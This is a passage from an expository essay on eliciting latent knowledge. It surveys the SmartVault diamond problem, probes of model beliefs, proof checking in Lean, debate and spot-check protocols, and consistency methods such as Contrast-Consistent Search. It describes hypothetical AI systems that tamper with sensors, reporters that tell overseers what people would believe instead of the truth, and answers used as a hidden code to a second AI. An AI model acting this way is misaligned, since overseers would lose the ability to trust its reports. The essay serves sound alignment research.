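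Another requirement, coherence, is that the verdicts fit together as beliefs do, though many other things also fit together. Uniformity requires the same method of reading the model to work for different subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. A method tested on known facts could then be used on unknown ones, but the evidence that it carries over would still come only from subjects where someone can check the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein also cite results by Marks and Tegmark in which truth seemed to correspond to different directions in a model's internal values for positive and negative statements about cities.

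The last requirement, use, is that the model should rely on the representation to work out its output. Researchers can test this by changing the representation and observing how the output changes. This is easy for grammar, where changing the representation of "people" from plural to singular should change the next word from "are" to "is". It is harder for beliefs, because their effects depend on what the model is trying to do. More accurate beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but their outputs would differ. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that nobody yet has a comprehensive test for use. They also leave open the possibility that language models have nothing that meets all four requirements.

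These requirements help in comparing probes, but they don't define a relation. A relation must either hold or fail for every answer, but nobody has settled how much accuracy or coherence is enough, or how to judge a representation that does well on one requirement and badly on another.

Knowledge is harder still, because most definitions of it combine belief with truth. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five definitions from philosophy to language models and tries some of them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals. Under one definition, a model knows something only if it is true and the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it,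 so Llama-3 did not know that platypuses are mammals. Under another, knowledge is justified true belief, and Llama-3 did know it, because it could give a correct step-by-step explanation. It also knew it under a looser definition, which requires only beliefs that probably lead to correct predictions on relevant matters, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always right.

The three definitions give different verdicts on the same model, and people's intuitions don't settle the matter. Fierro and colleagues asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists, whether language models currently know anything. Among the philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no, while the computer scientists split 34% to 31%. Even if everyone agreed on one of the definitions, applying it would require knowing the truth about platypuses, and in the diamond case nobody knows the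 truth.

### Interpretations that make the answers true

Training a reporter to translate honestly from the network's internal language into English would not avoid this problem. An honest translation requires someone to have settled what the internal values mean, and the answers that people supply in training are consistent with many interpretations of those values.

Suppose the predictor processes 1,000 scenes and its internal state is different for each. Take any list of 1,000 answers to the question of whether the diamond is in the vault, even one made up by tossing coins. There is a rule that assigns to each internal state the corresponding answer on the list. If we let that rule define what "the diamond is in the vault" means in the network, every answer on the list is true. Gödel's completeness theorem is much more general. It implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order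 logic is true under some interpretation. A large network provides plenty of material for building interpretations, but a finite one doesn't have enough for sentences that require infinitely many objects.

A rule that lists 1,000 cases is long and doesn't cover the next scene, so a training method that favours simple rules would avoid it. But the simplest rule that fits may not be the intended one. If the predictor has to forecast what people will do, it probably represents what an observer in the scene would think. One could interpret "the diamond is in the vault" as a claim about what that observer thinks. All the trainers' answers would then be true, including their mistakes, and the reporter would accurately translate the predictor's representation of what a deceived observer thinks. This interpretation is fairly simple, works for many subjects, and is about as coherent as people are.

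Of Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements, use seems the most likely to exclude the representation of what people think, because what the camera will show depends mainly on where things are. But when people are in front of the camera, a predictor may use this representation as well as the one of where things are. A researcher would then have to study how the network computes its forecasts and judge which of the two should be called "diamond".

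### Leaving it to human judgment

Christiano and colleagues accept this need for judgment. They write that they have no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect one until the problem is solved, and that until then "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". Their method is a kind of game in which one player proposes a way to train an honest reporter and another describes a situation in which it would fail. The second player has to show that the model really knew the better answer, and for this they list seven signs. Suppose that the reporter answers that the diamond is safe when in fact it is gone. The signs are then:

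- The question is clearly about something in the world, namely where the diamond is.
- The two answers are very different.
- The diamond's location has observable effects, which people roughly understand.
- The AI understands how people talk about such things, and would answer correctly where people can tell, if training rewarded it for doing so.
- The diamond's location matters to the task on which people trained the AI.
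- Some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks the location, and the AI does better at its task because of this.
- In this particular case, the same feature makes the AI's output much better than it would be if the diamond were still there.

They regard a case with all seven as strong evidence against a training method, but not as proof, because someone could still argue that the model didn't really know.

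They also want to leave aside unclear cases, such as one where the AI attributes flu to viruses and its owners attribute it to miasma, or bad air. They would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a convincing failure, because the owners' concept is too vague. But some questions involving difficult concepts still have clear answers. Suppose someone secretly replaces your chair with an identical one, a small piece at a time. Philosophers can argue about whether it is still the same chair, but it would be plainly wrong to tell you that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

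This approach lets research proceed without first settling what knowledge is. One clear failure is enough to reject a method that is meant to work in every case, and Christiano and colleagues say that all the methods they examined have clear failures. But these cases are easy to judge because the researchers made them up, stipulating that the diamond is gone and that the predictor contains a variable for what is at each point in space. The owner of a real vault doesn't know whether the diamond is gone or whether the predictor contains such a variable, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to test for the seven signs in an arbitrary situation.

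So the approach cannot certify an answer. For now, it also cannot yield a theorem of the kind that Bellare and Goldreich prove, since a statement about every model that knows something needs a definition of knowing. If a method survived every attempt to find a clear failure, the owner would have a reason to trust it, but still no way to check whether its answer about tonight's diamond was right.

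### Mathematics, where a program does the checking

In mathematics, AI systems now produce answers that come with a check of the cryptographic kind. Lean is a programming language and proof checker in which people or machines write mathematical proofs as code. Let x be a theorem stated in Lean and w a proof written in Lean. A program decides whether w proves x. (To get an NP relation in the strict sense, one must also limit the length of the proof.)

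On 23 November 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s that many regard as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. The conjecture concerns the permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers, which is like the determinant except that every minus sign in the formula becomes a plus. The proofs show that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps polynomial in n, although such circuits exist for the determinant. The next day, the complexity theorist Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that he still understood little of how the proofs worked. But both came with Lean versions, which he considers a much stronger guarantee of correctness than journals normally ask for.

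Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Nobody had to ask whether the models believed the theorem or what their internal values meant. Nor does a person have to read the proof, which would take about 200 days without a break at one line per second.

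People still have to judge whether the theorem in Lean is the one they meant. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, identifies this as the main concern, more than bugs in Lean. It is a much smaller task than checking the proof, because they only have to read the statement and the definitions it relies on.

A check of this kind may also help AI systems improve. They can generate thousands of attempts and keep the ones that pass, as in Tompa's factoring example. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. The lack of a quick check could be part of the reason, although open-ended projects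 are also longer and messier. The parallel with the vault is only partial, because reviewers can read a whole paper, while the owner can't see the state of the vault.

Lean can help the owner with part of her problem. An engineer could write down how the cameras, scales and locks work, and Lean could check a proof that the diamond must be in the vault if they all work as described and give tonight's readings. But the proof would be just as valid if a thief had tampered with the scales, because it assumes that the equipment works as described.

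## Relations checked by interaction, measurement or sampling

The most convenient check is a fast test that anyone can run alone, but cryptographers have others. A verifier can question the prover, ask a human judge about one disputed step, consult a trusted record, measure an object or draw her own samples. If she could use one of these to determine whether the diamond is in the vault, the lack of a fast test on strings would matter much less.

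### A snapshot from the middle of a long computation

Bellare and Goldreich apply their definition to one relation with no known fast test. It concerns machines that use little memory but may run for an exponential number of steps. For an input x that such a machine accepts, the witness is the machine's middle configuration, a snapshot of its memory halfway through the run. The snapshot is short, but to confirm it directly, one would have to follow the machine through the whole run.

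Shamir's interactive proof turns "the machine accepts x" into a formula whose first variables are the bits of the snapshot, and then turns the formula into arithmetic modulo a large prime. "Or" becomes addition, "and" becomes multiplication, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. "There is a bit a" becomes a sum over a = 0 and a = 1, and "for every bit a" becomes a product over the same values. The formula is true if the result is not zero.

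A small example is the formula "there are bits a and b such that, for every bit y, (a or y) and (not b or not y)". Its only solution is a = 1, b = 0. Multiplying the cases y = 0 and y = 1 gives a(a + 1)(2 − b)(1 − b), and summing over the four choices of a and b gives 4. We'll work modulo 101.

If the prover always convinces the verifier, the extractor can recover the bits one at a time. It first receives the polynomial that remains when a is left open, 2a² + 2a, which is 0 at a = 0 and 4 at a = 1, so the first bit is 1. It then continues as if the verifier had sent the challenge a = 1 and receives 2b² − 6b + 4, which is 4 at b = 0 and 0 at b = 1, so the second bit is 0.

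This simple method can fail with other provers. The real verifier picks her challenges at random from all the numbers below the prime, so she rarely sends 0 or 1. A prover could answer falsely on just those two challenges with little risk. Bellare and Goldreich's extractor therefore also sends random challenges and works back from the replies. For the challenges a = 5, 7 and 10, the second polynomial should have the constant terms 60, 11 and 18. Only one polynomial of degree at most 2 fits these values modulo 101, and it equals 4 at a = 1. The extractor finds the other coefficients in the same way, without sending the challenge a = 1.

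Some of the replies to random challenges may also be false, so the extractor has to test them, which it does by continuing the interactive proof. Suppose the prover sends 4 − 4a as its first polynomial, which would make the first bit 0. The values at 0 and 1 still add up to 4, as required. But after the challenge a = 5, the prover has to show that the value is 85 when the correct value is 60, so it must send another false polynomial. The verifier then picks a random b and computes the correct value from the formula herself. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree in at most two places, so the verifier will probably detect the false polynomial, and almost certainly will if the prime is large.

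The prover does most of the computation here, the extractor needs many conversations with it, and nobody has to trust anything except arithmetic. But the extractor can test a snapshot only while it has a convincing prover to interact with. Without the prover, there is no quick way to check a snapshot, whereas anyone given the number 7 can check it by computing 2^7.

The method also requires the verifier to evaluate the formula at numbers such as a = 5. A person or a camera can't answer a question in which a statement has the truth value 5. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the main theorems about interactive proofs become false once the computation can consult a black box such as a person or a camera.

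### Debates that end with a human judge

The proposed solution is to have two AI systems argue against each other. The black box, or oracle, represents human judgement and other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings. System A claims that a long computation with calls to the oracle ends in "yes", and system B disputes it. In the simplest protocol, A states the configuration at the midpoint of the computation, and B chooses which half to challenge. They repeat this on the chosen half, so twenty rounds reduce a computation of about a million steps to a single step. The verifier checks that step, and if it is a call to the oracle, she asks a person.

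In a more realistic version, people may disagree about the answers. Suppose A is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study as flawed. A must state how likely a human rater is to agree that it is flawed, say 3/4. If B objects, raters judge the study, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4. The number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the review, as long as small changes in the individual judgements have only a small effect on the conclusion. But even if a small change in the judgements changes the conclusion by no more than that amount, the constants in the published protocol require tens of millions of ratings of the disputed step.

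A debater may also know that its opponent is wrong without knowing where. Suppose debater A claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Debater B can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, but to pick a range that contains a factor, B would have to find a factor, which may be infeasible. So B loses the debate, though both debaters know that A's claim is false.

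*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by giving B an easier job. A divides its claim into subclaims, and B only estimates the probability that each is true. A then challenges one estimate as too high or too low and earns a reward that depends on the size of the error. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither system can tell which, B can give each a 90% chance of being true. A will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and so gain little.

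They prove that for every strategy of A, some B keeps A from profiting much from false claims on average. This B needs only moderately more computation than A if each round has few subclaims, but with ten subclaims, the bound on B's size already includes a factor of about a billion. The proof constructs B with a procedure that nobody can run, because it uses the true answers, so developers would have to rely on training to find a good B.

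An honest A can count on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority survives the discovery of serious flaws in a few of them. A mathematical proof usually doesn't survive one false step. When no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects true claims as well as false ones, which makes it less useful but not less safe. (The original definition of stability was mistaken and left an error in the main theorem, which the version of July 2026 corrects.)

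The final round still compares B's estimate with a human judgement. The theorems also depend on human judgement more fundamentally, because they define a right answer as one that follows from the oracle's answers. If the judge is asked only whether the video shows the diamond safe, and every judge would say yes, then "yes" is the right answer. The honest debater will defend it, and the judge will get the same answer the human simulator would give.

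Debate can do better than that when someone can break the evidence of tampering into small steps. B might point out the one action that moved a picture in front of the lens, and a judge who would never have found it among thousands might recognise it at once. This doesn't help when the tampering relies on physics no judge understands. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explicitly assumes that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions that people judge. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats systematic human error as a major open problem for debate. Judges tend to share biases, so consulting more of them may not help.

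### Spot checks on a single prover

Debate also needs two systems of similar ability, one of which argues for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that a single untrusted prover can be enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. They assume robustness because one false answer can change the result of other computations, such as whether the number of "yes" answers from the oracle is even, and the verifier would then have to check every answer.

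In one protocol, the prover runs the whole computation and writes down every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of this list, after which it can reveal single entries but cannot feasibly change them. It then gives a proof of knowledge of a list that has this fingerprint and leads the computation to "yes". Finally, the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the oracle those questions herself.

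Suppose a review involves 10,000 judgements and its conclusion would hold even if any 1% of them were wrong. The verifier checks 200 of the prover's answers, chosen at random. If more than 100 of the 10,000 answers are false, the chance that she misses all the false ones is at most 0.99^200, or about 13%. She can lower this chance by repeating the protocol.

This protocol checks two things. The first is whether the list leads to "yes", which depends only on strings, so it gives an ordinary NP relation and the usual kind of extractor can recover the list. The second is whether the list agrees with the world, and the verifier has to ask the oracle because the strings alone can't settle this. The protocol goes further than a Lean proof that the diamond is safe if the scales and cameras give true readings, because the verifier also tests some of the readings. But she tests them against the oracle,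 so if the oracle is a camera with a picture in front of it, the prover's false answers will agree with it.

### Relations that consult a trusted record

Some ordinary computer systems need proofs of knowledge for relations that nobody can fix in advance. An online storage service can save space by keeping one copy of each file, however many customers have it. A customer who wants to add a file that the service already holds can skip the upload, but must first show that she has the file. The right answers depend on what the service is storing, so the same pair of strings may be valid one day and invalid another.

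*Generalized Proofs of Knowledge with Fully Dynamic Setup* (Badertscher, Jost and Maurer, 2021) extends the definition to such cases under the name "agree-and-prove". The relation can depend on a setup, such as a database, a public ledger or a source of shared random values. The prover and verifier first agree on a statement, for instance that a certain file is in the database, and the prover then shows that she has a witness for it. The framework also covers two-factor login, where a person proves both that she knows a string and that she can use a physical token.

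This answers part of the argument about the two vaults. A relation on strings alone can't give different results for the same file of evidence, but one that also depends on a record can, if the two buildings have different records. Everyone must then trust the record. A storage service can keep an accurate record of its own files because they are already on its computers. For the vault, an equally good record would have to include the diamond's location, and the owner could simply read it.

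### A banknote that only its holder can measure

*Classical proofs of quantum knowledge* (Vidick and Zhang, 2020) applies a version of the same framework to a witness that is a physical state. Its first example is a banknote proposed by the physicist Wiesner. The banknote contains a row of particles, each of which stores one bit in one of two ways, called bases. Measuring a particle in the right basis returns its bit, but measuring it in the other basis returns a random bit and destroys the stored one. The bank chooses the bits and bases at random and keeps a secret list of both.

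To check a note, the bank sends the holder a randomly chosen measurement basis for each particle. The holder measures the particles in those bases and sends back the results. About half of the bases match the bank's secret list, and for those particles the result must equal the stored bit. Someone who has no note and guesses the results passes the check on any one particle with probability 3/4, and on twenty particles only about once in 300 attempts.

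The relation pairs a banknote's serial number with a quantum state, which it tests using the bank's secret list. The extractor must produce a state that is likely to pass, without seeing the list. Taking the particles just before the prover measures them isn't enough, because a prover could disturb them in a way that depends on the bank's challenge and still give the right results. Vidick and Zhang let the extractor run the prover's operations backwards and give the prover a quantum superposition of different challenges, neither of which the bank can do.

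They also prove that if such a proof left the state intact, someone with unlimited computing power could copy the state. The secret exponent in Schnorr's protocol can be reused for any number of logins, but checking a banknote generally uses it up, so repeating the check takes another banknote. A single check has a knowledge error close to 1, so the guarantee covers only provers that nearly always pass.

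The bank receives only strings, just as the owner of the vault does, and it doesn't have to trust the holder's measuring equipment. Someone without the note can also send strings, but she doesn't know which one the bank will accept. This works because the bank made the note and kept its description secret, which nobody did for the diamond. Keeping one of these notes beside the diamond and challenging the vault every night wouldn't show that the diamond is still there, because a thief could take it and leave the note. He could also take both and send the right results from home, since the protocol tests whether someone can use the note, not where it is.

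### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

Arms inspectors may have to establish what is inside a sealed container. Under a disarmament treaty, a country might present an object as a nuclear warhead to be dismantled. The inspectors want to know that it isn't a fake, but the country doesn't want them to learn how its warheads work. In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a solution that borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

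The inspectors send neutrons through the object and count how many reach each detector. These counts would reveal the design, so before the measurement the country secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If a genuine warhead would add about 300 at one detector and the agreed total is 1,000, the country loads that detector with 700. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 1,000, and the inspectors learn nothing about the design. A fake that absorbs neutrons differently produces a visible pattern of departures from 1,000.

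The country could try to load the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors have it prepare two sets of detectors, and they choose at random which set to use on the object and which on a reference warhead. If the country has prepared one set for the genuine warhead and the other for a fake, it has an even chance of being caught each time.

The check compares two physical objects, so no one has to write down what makes something a warhead. Instead, the inspectors need good reason to believe that the reference is genuine, perhaps because they picked it themselves from a missile in service. They must also be sure that the country can't interfere with the neutron source or the detectors after the random choice. The owner of the vault could use a reference diamond in a similar way, but she would have to do it in a building run by the SmartVault's AI.

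### Claims about whole populations

Other interactive proofs concern explicitly empirical claims. In 2018, Chiesa and Gur studied proofs about an unknown probability distribution that the verifier can sample. For example, the prover may send her a full description of the distribution, and she checks whether her samples fit it. If there are N possible values, she needs on the order of √N samples.

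Suppose a prover claims that a factory uses all of a million serial numbers equally often. In 5,000 random samples, you would expect about 12 pairs with the same number if the claim is true, and about 25 if the factory uses only half of the numbers. You can tell the two cases apart fairly well after seeing less than 1% of the numbers. Herman and Rothblum showed in 2022 that a prover can also help a verifier check quantities such as a distribution's entropy, even if she doesn't trust the prover. With this help she needs roughly √N samples, where N is the number of possible values. Without it she would need nearly N.

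The verifier has to trust the samples, because a prover that can choose which items reach her can make almost any distribution look right. Even perfect samples support a claim about the population, not about one item in it. Tests of forecasters have a further difficulty, since each day's outcome may come from a different distribution.

### Random visits to a thousand vaults

Sampling might still be the most practical of these methods for vaults. Suppose a company owns 1,000 of them, and the reporter has to state tonight whether each one contains its diamond. The company then picks 50 at random and sends guards to check them. If more than 100 of the 1,000 answers are false, the chance that all 50 checked answers are correct is at most 0.9^50, or about 1 in 200. This bound holds regardless of the AI's knowledge or goals and requires no definition of belief.

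But if only one answer is false, the guards will miss it 95% of the time. The company learns that most of its diamonds are safe, but the owner of a single vault wants to know whether hers is. The calculation also assumes that the AI can't predict which vaults the guards will visit, can't put the diamond back before they arrive, and can't deceive them when they do. The last assumption fails in Christiano and colleagues' hardest cases, where the tampering would fool any person who looked, so a visit would confirm the false answer. Random visits let the company draw conclusions about 1,000 vaults from 50 expensive inspections, but they don't help if an inspection can't reveal whether the diamond is there.

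The guards also need to know what counts as a pass. In all their protocols, Chen and colleagues give the verifier a description of the computation she wants done, and they leave open how she could verify a task without one. To check for a diamond, the guards could carry a common handheld tester that measures how well a stone conducts heat. This excludes glass, but moissanite, a synthetic stone that costs far less than diamond, conducts heat well enough to pass. If the AI searches for actions that make the tester light up, it may well put moissanite on the pedestal.

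## Consistency constraints as a substitute

Anyone can check whether the reporter's answers fit together without knowing which of them are true, and this may expose false answers. If the reporter says the diamond is safe when it is gone, its answers about the thief, the alarm, the camera and the weight on the pedestal must all be consistent with that false answer. True answers are already consistent because they describe the same world. Similarly, moissanite passes the handheld tester, but a jeweller with a magnifying glass can tell it from diamond because only moissanite splits light into two beams.

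### Opposite answers to opposite statements

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built a method on this idea and called it Contrast-Consistent Search. It starts with yes-or-no questions and writes out both answers to each, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A language model reads both texts, and a small probe turns the model's internal values for each into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the answer is true. Nobody tells the probe which answers are right. Training adjusts it to make two penalties small. If p⁺ is the number for "yes" and p⁻ the number for "no", these are

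consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to everything, but its confidence loss would be 0.25. A probe that gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no" also has a consistency loss of zero, and its confidence loss is only 0.01.

A probe could also score perfectly by detecting whether the text ends in "yes". To prevent this, the method first subtracts the average internal values of all the "yes" texts from those of each "yes" text, and does the same for the "no" texts.

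Burns and colleagues tried the method on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five language models of the time, its answers were right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. In another test, they put absurd statements before each question, for instance that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the probe seemed to read something that the model's output had stopped showing. (Correct statements in the same place had a similar effect on the models, so the strange format may have done the damage, not the falsehoods.)

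Swapping the numbers, so that "yes" gets 0.1 and "no" gets 0.9, leaves the consistency loss at 0 and the confidence loss at 0.01, but the probe now classifies cats as non-mammals. A probe that is wrong about every question therefore scores as well as one that is right about every question. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by trying both readings and reporting the more accurate one, which requires knowing the right answers.

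They also suggested a way to do without them. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Spain" in different groups. One of the two must be false, so "cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" must be false, and the group the probe puts it in is the false one. This works in principle if the model can evaluate such compound sentences.

### Labels that predict one another

A later method, Internal Coherence Maximization, adds a much richer consistency constraint (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*). It takes a set of unlabelled examples, such as proposed solutions to school mathematics problems, and labels each one "true" or "false".

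The first part of a label set's score, mutual predictability, measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the labels. For three labels, the sum is about −0.3 if each gets a probability of 0.9, and about −2.1 if each gets 0.5. Labels should be easy to predict if they all follow one concept that the model already has, such as mathematical correctness. They would also be easy to predict if they were all the same, so the second part of the score is a penalty for contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to one problem as true.

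Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or returns to one it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the pair and keeps the one with the best score.
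4. It accepts the change if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen, it may still accept the change, but with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.

The last rule lets the search escape from a bad start. With the published settings, the search at first accepts about 37% of changes that lower the score by 10, but after a thousand steps it accepts only about one in 2,500.

Wen and colleagues then trained the model on the labels it had produced. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems was 77.0%, compared with 78.1% after training on the correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, its accuracy was 90.9% with its own labels and 92.0% with the correct ones. Contrast-Consistent Search reached 67% and 63% on the same two tasks. On a third task, judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, the model reached 68.0% with its own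 labels and 65.5% with labels from paid workers. At a larger scale, an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, trained with a reward model that used no human labels, did about as well overall as one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, though it was worse at mathematics and coding.

The task most relevant to the vault is one that people do badly. The model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. Five human annotators got only 60% right. Internal Coherence Maximization got about 80% right, as did training on the correct answers, which were available because the bloggers had stated their gender. The annotators' labels never contradicted each other about a pair, so they would have passed the algorithm's logical check, but the algorithm evidently did not settle on what the annotators believed. This is the best evidence so far that choosing labels that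 fit together can lead to better answers than those of the people asking.

Logical consistency may not be the main reason the method works. When Wen and colleagues removed the check for contradictions, the results on TruthfulQA became only moderately worse, while on the helpfulness task the search almost always ended up giving every example the same label. They regard mutual predictability as more important. But mutual predictability depends on which concepts are natural to the model, and truth is not guaranteed to be the most natural one.

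To show this, they imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and collected pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun" and counted as better. The model had to judge which poem was better, and the algorithm did no better than guessing. This is unsurprising, because no method could have guessed the preference from the poems alone. But the algorithm still returned a set of labels, and no one can tell from a score based on how well labels fit each other that they answer a different question from the one the person had in mind.

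### A million consistent stories

Consistency constraints provide a checkable witness, which claims about the world seemed to lack. Let x be a list of statements with rules about how their truth values must fit together, and let w assign "true" or "false" to each statement. A program can quickly check whether w obeys the rules, so the pairs (x, w) that pass form an NP relation. An extractor could test its output and try again if the test failed, as in Tompa's factoring example.

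A witness for this relation doesn't have to be true. For twenty unrelated statements and their negations, there are 2^20 (about a million) assignments that give each statement and its negation opposite values, and only one of them is correct. Adding compound sentences does not reduce this number, because whatever values the twenty statements have, you can work out matching values for every "and" and "or". The trick with cats and Paris only rules out a probe that reverses everything, including compound sentences, because "and" would then behave like "or".

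Statements about the world are usually related, and these relations rule out many combinations of truth values. For example, a diamond can't be in the vault and in a robber's pack at the same time. If only one combination were possible, as in a sudoku, the owner could determine what is true from consistency alone. But the SmartVault's video is consistent with both a safe diamond and a picture of one placed in front of the lens. More sensors would add constraints that the false explanation must satisfy, but they wouldn't rule it out if the AI can tamper with them too.

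Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false story will always pass the consistency checks. Otherwise, they argue, the checks alone would determine the truth, whereas in practice people choose between consistent stories by other means, such as a preference for simple models that have worked before. They offer this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. It also leaves open whether a reporter could find such a story with little computation. Lies get harder to maintain as questions are added, so answering honestly might take the least work.

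### The "look consistent" game

The human simulator treats each scene separately, so comparing scenes might expose it. If two scenes are nearly identical but the tampering is obvious in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one looks suspicious. An appendix to the 2021 report contains a subtler worked example.

A robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Over many scenes, it stops him 1% of the time, and 1% of the time it tampers with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. Some plans contain a step X, perhaps repeated access to one memory location, that looks innocent but starts an attack on the camera. When a plan contains X, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering. A person who sees X but doesn't understand it still assigns tampering a 1% chance. Both assign a 1% chance to the SmartVault stopping the robber.

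In scenes with X, the diamond appears safe about half the time. A person would think that the system had either tampered with the camera or stopped the robber, that each was equally likely, and that there was rarely a reason to suppose both. The human simulator gives the answers a person would, so over all the scenes with X it assigns a probability of about 25% to tampering and about 25% to a safe diamond, but less than 1% to both together. If the two were independent, that last figure would be about 6%. The direct translator assigns 49% to tampering and 1% to a safe diamond, and shows no such pattern. People could penalise a reporter whenever one event seems to rule out the other for no physical reason.

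A reporter trained under this penalty could still avoid it without translating directly. It would start with the human simulator's answers, look for pairs of events that are suspiciously correlated, and adjust its answers to offset the correlation without changing what the camera should show. To choose the right adjustments, it must find where people's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor many times would take a lot of computation, but a model only slightly better than a person's might reveal the same errors. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the person's model, a model twice the size of the person's would take almost no computation by comparison, while the direct translator's computation might grow with the size of the predictor.

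So a reporter might find it easier to look consistent than to translate honestly. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", and they think it quite possible that some consistency check would give honest translation a large advantage. They also say they don't know how to define the checks in general. A person has rough expectations, such as that a block at rest will still be there a moment later, but some of them are mistaken. Strict checks would penalise the direct translator for disagreeing with her mistakes, and checks loose enough to allow for those mistakes might not exclude anything.

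In a prize contest for ideas about the problem, some entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. They hoped that honest answers would be the most useful. But the reporter could also help the second AI by sending information in code, choosing made-up answers to questions that people can't check. Several entrants wanted to prevent this with consistency constraints. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* answers that some facts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, have hardly any connection to the others, so the reporter could still use them as a code. Avoiding questions about the moon would not be enough, because the owner most wants to know whether tampering happened, and the observations don't settle that whenever people think tampering is possible.

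### Bananas, sheds and Alice

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that answers can satisfy the constraints of Contrast-Consistent Search and still be wrong. For any function h that labels each question 0 or 1, a probe that outputs h(q) for the "yes" text of each question q and 1 − h(q) for the "no" text has zero loss. The two outputs sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero, and one of them is 0, so the confidence loss is zero. This holds whether h tracks the truth, the length of the question or a series of coin tosses.

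Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers them. It shows that replacing both of a probe's numbers by one minus themselves, on any set of questions, leaves the loss unchanged. An accurate probe can therefore be turned into a probe for anything else with the same loss. The theorem uses a slightly corrected confidence loss, because the original favours low numbers. Under the original, the pair 0.8 and 0.1 has a confidence loss of 0.01, while its reversal, 0.2 and 0.9, has 0.04. The corrected version also counts how close the numbers come to 1, and gives 0.01 for both pairs.

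These theorems establish that wrong probes with perfect scores exist, but not that training finds them. The probes in use were linear, so they add up the internal values with fixed weights and cannot represent most arbitrary divisions of the questions. Which probe training finds depends on what is prominent in the model's internal values. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

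In one experiment, the model read film reviews, and the probe had to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The experimenters added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each review. Accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the Contrast-Consistent Search probes had instead learned to detect which word had been added, some of them perfectly.

That setup is unrealistic, so another experiment added the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. In a subtler version, the text explained, with examples, that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, but it didn't include her answer for the example being tested. Almost half of the Contrast-Consistent Search probes reproduced her wrong answers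 about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. Two simpler methods, which look for the main differences between the paired texts and ignore consistency, mostly still gave the right answers here. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-trained model, followed Alice's stated opinion reliably only after she had repeated it several times.

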